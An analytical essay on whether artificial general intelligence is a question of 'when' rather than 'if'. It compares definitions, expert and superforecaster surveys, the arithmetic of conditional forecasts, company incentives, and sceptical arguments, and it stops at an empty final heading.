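# Is general AI a matter of "when" rather than "if"? The evidence on timing and the weight of company forecasts

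## What "general AI", "if" and "when" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human mental work at least as well as people. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing very well, such as playing chess. In the 1990s, at a low point for the field, the few researchers who aimed to build such machines had to argue that the goal made sense. Now several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, and the usual question is when it will come. The change may be due to better evidence, a habit of speech, or the interests of companies that sell AI. Judging between these explanations requires some definitions, because "AGI", "if" and "when" can each mean several things.

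The term caught on among those 1990s outsiders. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about thinking machines. They wanted machines with broad abilities and expected them to surpass the human level eventually. Many people have since confused breadth with superhuman skill, but a machine can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were clumsy but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better from far less reading, so for him AGI is still to come. The two could agree on every test result and still disagree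 about whether AGI has arrived.

### Where the bar sits

The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contains the best-known company definition of general AI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it makes up "most". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead uses "most cognitive tasks", according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a paper that treats company definitions as political instruments. An AI with no robot body might meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's if manual work makes up enough of the economy.

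The term AGI also appeared in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from OpenAI's April 2018 charter onward. A 2023 agreement, which the press uncovered a year later, defined AGI as systems able to generate roughly $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they dropped the clause in April 2026.

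Researchers who run surveys have mostly used a much higher bar. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) asked 352 AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) still uses this definition. It excludes aspects of tasks where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and respondents are told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

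The same surveys included a question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have factored in adoption despite being told not to. A change of wording moved the date by about seventy years, so a forecast is nearly useless without its definition.

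Surveys that use the same label can also define it differently. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "HLMI" too, but defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far easier standard to meet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches the older wording to the dates from the newer survey.

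Two other definitions of general AI are common. Some forecasters ask when AI will match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This is stricter than any comparison with typical workers, though it excludes physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, rather than with workers in particular jobs. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then a current model, scored 57%, with the worst gaps in long-term memory storage.

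The choice of definition can change whether current systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they do, because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the main families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological testing or the efficiency of learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The results depend on one author's scoring and on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they are out of date. The disagreement between definitions is the useful finding, and newer models would remove it only if they met every definition.

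OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, 2026). Asked whether his statement was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Nobody can check whether OpenAI has reached AGI in that sense, and the claim has no bearing on HLMI, which requires machines that can do every task.

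### Capability, use and economic change

Even forecasters who agree on how capable general AI must be may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when widely used products and workflows contain it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the economic effect. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

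The gaps can be long. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment, so the delay for AI need not match the one for electricity. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects slow diffusion, divides the sequence more finely into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model belongs to the first stage and a code editor built on it to the second, and Narayanan warns that tests of the model do not show whether the product is useful.

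The definitions sit at different points along this sequence. HLMI concerns only capability, since respondents are told to ignore adoption. OpenAI's old contractual bar leaned towards use, because profits depend on customers. "Transformative AI", another common target, means AI with effects that rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so by definition it cannot arrive before the economy has changed. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold would bring sudden effects. "AGI by 2035", on its own, is best read as a claim about capability.

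### The chance of arrival and the conditional date

Every forecast of the form "AGI by year *t*" is a product of two numbers:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI ever arrives) × P(AGI by year *t*, given that it arrives)

The "if" is the probability that general AI ever arrives, and the "when" is the date it arrives, assuming it does. Nobody could score a forecast about "ever", because it has no deadline. A distant year such as 2100 can stand in for it. The "if" and the "when" must use the same definition of general AI.

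Four invented forecasters show how the factors come apart.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2100 | Chance by 2040, if it arrives by 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Chloe | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Dev | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Ana and Ben share a conditional date, since both expect AGI in about 2040 if it comes at all. But Ben thinks AGI probably won't arrive this century, so if an interviewer asked him for the year by which AGI is as likely as not to exist, he couldn't truthfully name any year before 2100. Chloe and Dev agree on how likely AGI is to arrive but disagree on when. Both give it a 90% chance and might say "it's a matter of when", yet Chloe thinks AGI by 2040 is eight times as likely as Dev does. A government planning for the 2030s would learn very little from their agreement.

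Each year that passes without AGI is evidence on both factors. Suppose 2040 passes without AGI, and Ana and Ben have had no other reason to change their minds. Ana's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 falls from 95% to about 90%, and Ben's falls from 40% to 25%. Someone who starts out nearly sure of the "if" can wait a long time without changing their estimate much.

Forecasters often express the same thing as a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A steady hazard of 5% from 2027 onwards gives about 51% by the end of 2040 and 98% by the end of 2100. If the hazard never fell, arrival would be certain in the long run, so anyone who doubts that general AI will ever arrive must expect the hazard to fall towards zero. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, gives one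 reason why it might fall. Companies probably cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing power much past 2030, so if AGI has not arrived by then, the yearly probability starts to fall.

### What "not if but when" can mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that the chance of AGI arriving is 100%, or so close that the difference can be ignored. An argument for this would have to rule out everything that could prevent AGI, including an unforeseen technical obstacle, a lasting ban, and a war or collapse that ends the research. The only alternative is to show that an existing system already meets the chosen definition of AGI. This is easy if the definition is loose, but being sure of AGI because chatbots can already converse about anything is not a reason to be sure of HLMI. The claim also can't be tested if it has no deadline, because no number of years without AGI would prove it wrong.

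A more modest speaker means that AGI is very likely by a stated date, such as 90% likely by 2100. Ordinary evidence can support this claim if it gives reason to think that AGI is possible and that people will keep trying to build it, and some measure of how much work remains and how fast it is progressing. Unless the speaker specifies what counts as AGI, the year and the probability, the claim can't turn out to be wrong. Dev can hold this view and still expect no AGI before 2040.

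Often, though, speakers who use the phrase assume, without arguing for it, that general AI will arrive, and go on to discuss dates or consequences. Survey designers do this openly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, includes a question that tells respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then asks how good or bad its effects would be. That assumption is reasonable in a survey question, but it would be a mistake to treat the answers as evidence that HLMI is coming.

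A less obvious form of the same problem affects the dates themselves. The 2023 ESPAI round asked respondents to forecast HLMI on the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes some of the ways HLMI might never arrive. Grace and colleagues then fitted each person's answers to a gamma distribution, in which the total probability always approaches 100% over time. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever exist is therefore counted in the average as expecting it very late. This is a reasonable way to summarise opinion about timing, but it makes 2047 close to a date conditional on HLMI arriving, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that HLMI will arrive at all.

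### Providers, non-providers and commercial momentum

Much of the public confidence about AGI comes from people with a stake in it. A provider is a company that builds and sells frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, together with its leaders and staff. Everyone else, from university researchers to professional forecasters, is a non-provider. Providers see unreleased systems but also gain when investors and customers believe AGI is near, so their forecasts may be both better informed and more biased.

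Commercial momentum is the growth of investment, revenue, product releases and public promises in the AI industry. One way it can affect a forecast is by causing progress, because money buys chips, data and researchers. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. The respondents judged that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held AI back the most, and that less funding would also have held it back substantially. Investment can have this effect even if investors have misjudged the technology.

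Momentum can also be evidence about progress if the people spending the money know something that outsiders do not. Sarma and colleagues treat large technology firms' investment, which they put at more than $300 billion a year, as an implicit forecast. They add that the biggest spenders are often the firms with the boldest timelines, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other. They also say that a firm may spend only because it fears a rival will get there first.

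The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by dividing its probability if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If fear of rivals would produce the same spending whether AGI were five years away or fifty, the ratio is 1, and the spending is not evidence for either date. The data centres could still make AGI arrive sooner. A forecaster who has already projected the growth of computing power has counted that effect, and should predict an earlier date only to the extent that the investors know something the projection leaves out.

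## How far opinion has moved from whether to when

AI researchers now expect general AI more than a decade sooner than they did in 2022. Survey designers have seldom asked separately whether it will arrive at all, but the few answers suggest that most researchers had stopped doubting it well before ChatGPT, and that mainly the expected date has changed since. This evidence is patchy because hardly any two surveys used the same question with the same kind of people.

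### Questions that begin with "when"

AI researchers have been asking when instead of whether since at least 1972. That year, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the answers, which have no entry for "never" and add up to only 62%. The other 38% may have doubted that it would ever happen, or may have skipped the question.

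Many prominent AI researchers attended a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the field's founding workshop there. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines could first simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than fifty years. Yet on the same day only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The words "every other aspect" probably account for much of the difference.

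Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, came closer to measuring whether respondents expected HLMI at all. They wrote to 549 people in four groups (attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field) and got 170 replies. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without serious disruption, then name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, on Müller and Bostrom's easier definition. For each probability, they could pick any year up to 5000 or choose "never".

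Someone who ticked "never" could still expect HLMI to exist. A person who thinks it 85% likely, for example, should tick "never" for the 90% mark, because their probability never gets that high. Twenty-eight people (16.5%) ticked it for the 90% mark, so they put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 90%. Seven (4.1%) ticked it for the 50% mark, which means they thought HLMI would probably never exist, and two ticked it for the 10% mark. But 17.8% had ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in an earlier question about research approaches. Taken literally, that implies "never" at every mark, yet most of them evidently didn't answer that way. The share of real doubters among those who replied could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 18%, even assuming no wars or collapses.

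Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly matters for the 50% date, since adding seven people to the late end of a list of 170 barely shifts its middle. It matters more for the 90% date, which they report as 2075. If the 28 people who answered "never" count as later than any year, the middle respondent falls about 60% of the way through the list of dates rather than halfway, so the true figure is probably later than 2075.

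The ESPAI researchers kept the assumption of undisrupted science in their HLMI question. In the 2023 round, respondents typed numbers into text fields, and half of them were asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents who meant "never" could only enter a very large number, and some apparently did. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) analysed the raw answers and found that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

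The other half of the respondents gave the probability of arrival within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. This version leaves more room for doubt, because respondents can easily answer 0%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that it also produces much later dates, with an even chance of HLMI in 34 years, compared with 17 years among people who had to supply the years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and the ESPAI researchers give them equal weight. A question that assumes the probability will reach 90% may well encourage people to think that it will, and soon.

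### The researchers' dates

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Of the four groups surveyed, attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies, had the earliest median, 2040. The most cited authors, who had less reason to be enthusiasts, had the latest, 2050.

On ESPAI's much stricter definition, the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. Because the definitions differ, comparing these dates with the earlier survey's doesn't show that researchers lost confidence and then regained it. The wording stayed nearly the same across the ESPAI rounds, however, and the forecast date moved one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months.

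ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two of those rounds. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Respondents hardly changed their forecasts for particular skills, which is more puzzling. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of just one year. A general change of mood could explain this pattern, or the dates may have had little room to move earlier because respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI also moved little, from 2029 to 2027.

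The forecast for full automation of labour fell further, from 2164 to 2116, but was still about seventy years later than the forecast for HLMI. The gap has been more than sixty years in all three rounds. It can't be due to different kinds of people answering, because the survey team randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had also meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation.

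Besides the possible misreadings about physical work and adoption, the questions differ in two other ways. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, so respondents to the occupations question could count wars and collapses as reasons for delay.

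Disruption probably explains less of the gap than the hard cases and the different readings of the question. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, the typical respondent would have to think it had about an 80% chance of stopping the research, which is hard to believe.

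Adamczewski treats the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and combines the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them is reasonable if the gap is purely an effect of wording, but less so if respondents had two different events in mind. Adamczewski also finds that the earlier HLMI date has been far more widely reported than the date for full automation, so most people who have heard of the survey have heard only the HLMI date.

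AI researchers in 2023 were also still divided over whether machines would be able to take over every occupation this century, which the average doesn't show. Adamczewski found one big cluster of respondents who put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero and another who put it near 100%. Under the original averaging method, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI. Opinion on HLMI was less polarised but still varied widely. Even without the most extreme 15% at each end, the chances people gave for HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date, only 10% said "a lot", so researchers seem to overestimate how much they agree.

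The next ESPAI round, from 2024, again points towards earlier dates. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The opinions were already old when they were published, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### A survey that asks both questions

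The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, had separate questions for "if" and "when". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability of AGI before 2100, then the year they would expect it if it did arrive by then.

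AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person, though HLMI doesn't have to be on sale. A footnote to the same article describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter than the 90th percentile.

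The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the experts' forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives the overall chances:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which lies halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' even-odds date for AGI is about 2057. The 2050 date is easy to mistake for it. The Institute's own heading mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaving out the condition that was in the question. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, also gives the panel's median date simply as 2050 in its opening summary.

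Multiplying the medians gives only an approximation, because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 72% and 6%, and the median of those is 50%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, which seems likely to be roughly true.

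A bigger complication is that panellists were forecasting whether more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. The 80% is therefore a forecast of a vote, which could come before or after AGI itself. One panellist might expect AGI in 2045 but a majority only in 2050, after years of argument over the last few occupations. Another might expect the panel to get carried away and declare AGI too early. The Institute has dealt with this problem before. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, it responded to criticism by rewording an earlier result, replacing a plain probability with the share of panellists that experts expected to choose a scenario.

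Much of the remaining 20% in the LEAP answers may reflect an expectation that AGI will arrive later, rather than doubt that it is possible, although medians can't show how any one expert was thinking. The overall chances imply a hazard rate (the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) of a little under 2% a year up to 2039, between 2.5% and 3% from then until 2065, and about 2% for the rest of the century. Doubt about whether AGI is possible would make this rate fall towards zero, but it is still about 2% when the question closes. If it stayed there, the remaining 20% would halve by about 2135.

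### Has the "if" moved at all?

The best earlier comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 forecasters had to predict accurately and persuade each other, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports that the median superforecaster said 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%.

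Dividing the 2050 figure by the 2100 figure gives the conditional chance, which makes it possible to set the tournament beside LEAP:

| Group and year | Chance of AGI by 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives by 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 74.8% | about 27% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 80% | just over 50% | just over 40% |
| Experts, 2022 | 85% | about 54% | 45.5% |
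| Experts, 2026 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The superforecasters' estimates fit the idea that the expected date of AGI has moved a lot and the chance of its arrival only a little. If they had changed their minds only about whether AGI will arrive, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 would have risen from 20.5% to about 22%. It roughly doubled, so nearly all of the change concerns the date. This is partly because the chance of arrival started at 75% and had little room to rise. Still, the estimates show no sign that the group doubted AGI in 2022 and has since changed its mind.

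The experts' figures did not move towards AGI, and if anything moved slightly away from it. But only 12 to 15 experts answered the tournament question, so their medians could easily be off by ten points or more. The shift among thousands of ESPAI respondents is much better evidence of how opinion has changed among AI researchers.

The two questions also have different judges. One philosopher who has written about machine intelligence for decades might recognise AGI sooner than the majority of a large panel, which also has to consider whether the system is on sale and what it costs. If so, the superforecasters' dates have moved even more than the table shows. Hadshar's article includes a cautionary example of how much such differences can matter. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of just 13% for AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for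 human labour, or an equally profound change in the world. A straight line between the tournament's answers for 2050 and 2100 would put the chance at about 42%. The follow-up had no rewards for accuracy and more people answered it, but the gap of nearly thirty points is larger than the whole change between 2022 and 2026.

Asking the same people the same question twice avoids most of these problems. LEAP has done this, although its question was about the effects of AI and not AGI itself. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in Wave 8, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters, who were already following AI closely, to forecast how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50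 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one point.

These forecasts may already be out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that progress has been faster than both experts and superforecasters expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably exist in 2027. Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so the date leaves out the possibility that people choose to stop, much as Müller and Bostrom left out disruption in 2012.

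## The argument that general AI will arrive, premise by premise

Anyone who thinks that general AI will probably arrive this century is committed to four claims:

1. Nothing in physics or mathematics rules out a machine that does human mental work.
2. Somebody will find a method for building one.
3. People will keep trying until they succeed.
4. The machine's abilities will cross a line that counts as general AI.

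All four premises have to hold, so the chance of arrival can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise. Critics usually accept some premises and reject others. Many well-known sceptics about today's AI doubt only a particular method.

### Nothing rules it out

The human brain is a physical object, and it does every kind of mental work that people can do. Some arrangement of matter can therefore do that work. This argument doesn't show that a digital computer can do what a brain does, or that engineers could find the right program with the time and money they have.

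The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that people rely on bodily skill and a feel for what matters in a situation, and that no programmer could write these down as rules. This was a good criticism of the AI of the time, which consisted largely of hand-written rules. It has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from stated rules. The idea that intelligence needs a body survives, and many robotics researchers agree with it. In the robotics chapter of its report on the future of AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that machines can get common sense only by interacting with the world, but finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that perform at the human level or beyond.

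Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their minds can't be running on rules of that kind. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules a brain might follow. Even if Penrose is right, his argument excludes only ordinary computers. He allows that thought may be another kind of computation, as Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), and engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

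Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a more recent objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that a computer could think in principle, but use a mathematical proof to argue that finding the right program by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing is enough. For instance, if every extra bit of detail in a situation doubled the work, sixty bits would take about a billion billion steps. They conclude that it is false to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future.

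They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds to situations as a person might. The bar is very low. If B is the set of all possible responses and B_s is the set of human-like responses to a situation s, the program A needs only to satisfy

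Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

where ε is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too quickly. If one response in four is human-like, guessing works 25% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

The proof is by contradiction and relies on a puzzle that is intractable under standard assumptions. The solver gets inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues feed it the puzzle's data, as if the inputs were situations and the labels were behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, the labels must have been predictable. A fast method for building human-like AI would therefore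 solve the intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds the error in the step that replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's data. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on arbitrary data, because human behaviour is highly structured and the method can exploit that structure. Records of people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

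The proof would be difficult to repair. Someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, then show that it is hard to learn even for methods that happen to suit it, as some kinds of neural network suit photographs. The theorem also concerns programs that imitate people, whereas most definitions of general AI require only that a machine do the same work, as a calculator does arithmetic without reproducing human mistakes.

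Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to object that chatbots already seem human. They reply that these systems are "decoys" that fail rigorous tests. But their own standard for success is barely above chance, and they apply the theorem to single capacities such as language as well as to the whole mind. No single working system could refute the theorem, because it is about how the required computing resources grow as the problem gets larger. Still, it is hard to believe that programs able to hold long, sensible conversations do no better than chance at choosing human-like replies. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that being possible in principle doesn't make AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

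Evolution offers a more general reason to distrust such proofs. Guerzhoy argues in the 2026 paper that if no physical process could produce human-level language users with feasible resources, their appearance on Earth would have been an almost impossibly lucky accident. The argument is limited because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and because anyone asking the question must live where intelligent life arose, however rare it is. But engineers don't have to start from nothing, because they can study brains and train models on an enormous written record of human thought.

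### Somebody will find a method

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy mainly sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit proposed. Some sceptics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, while others hold that it would take too much computing, that the models can't represent the necessary knowledge, or that language isn't computation at all. A surprising number of these arguments turn out to be more modest claims that the models can't *learn* the skill from a feasible amount of data. This objection applies to one way of building general AI, and a different method might avoid it.

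The simplest candidate method is to keep making current systems bigger. *Position* (2026), which favours a different method, quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that a broadly capable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". The researchers' confidence comes from *scaling laws*, regular patterns in how a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more computing power and data. As Sarma and colleagues summarise the case, these laws have held across several orders of magnitude, nobody has a principled reason to expect them to fail at a particular size, and developers can make up for a shortage of human text with artificial data.

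But the same laws describe diminishing returns. If error is proportional to computing power to the −0.05, for example, doubling the computing power cuts error by about 3.4%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. *Position* argues that this creates a bottleneck, and that systems which plan, use tools and work together are a better way forward. However, a small fall in prediction error can sometimes bring a large gain in useful ability, and nobody knows how far error must fall before a system counts as general AI.

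Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reports. LeCun thinks these systems lack an internal model of how the world works, contact with the world through the senses, and the ability to plan. Guerzhoy points out that a sufficiently large neural network could in principle represent a model of the world, so the question is whether it can learn one, particularly from text alone.

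LeCun nonetheless expects general AI to arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe his proposed alternative, a design that learns abstract representations by observing the world rather than by predicting words. They also quote his 2024 statement that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a chance that it takes much longer. They place the psychologist Gary Marcus at the more sceptical end of the same camp because he doubts how far deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) can go.

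François Chollet bases his objection on how language models fail. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes how they handled altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about choosing between three doors. The models tended to give the famous answer even when it no longer made sense. Developers then patched the failing prompts one at a time, but small changes to a patched prompt made the models fail again. If this is how models improve, a high test score may reflect thousands of repairs rather than a general ability. The best counterevidence is good results on problems nobody could have patched in advance, and such results have become much more common since Chollet described these failures.

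#### The survey about scaling

The most quoted evidence that researchers share these doubts is a survey that accompanied the AAAI report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

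The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% (about 147 people) answered those on robots. This also affects The Decoder's statement that more than 60% of researchers think human-like reasoning would need to be at least half "symbolic", meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The AAAI report gives 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions, which is roughly 160 people, or a third of all respondents.

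More importantly, the question was about only one route to AGI. A respondent could give scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2100 and, if it fails, give all other methods together a 75% chance. That person would be among the 76%, yet would put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, the same as LEAP's median expert. The 76% is good evidence that researchers in early 2025 expected to need new ideas, but it doesn't show whether they expected anyone to find them.

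*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also cites the survey as showing that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is a preference about research priorities, and it does not show that respondents doubt AGI will arrive. Someone could hold it because they think AGI is impossible, or because they think it is coming and are worried about it.

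#### How the grounds for doubt have aged

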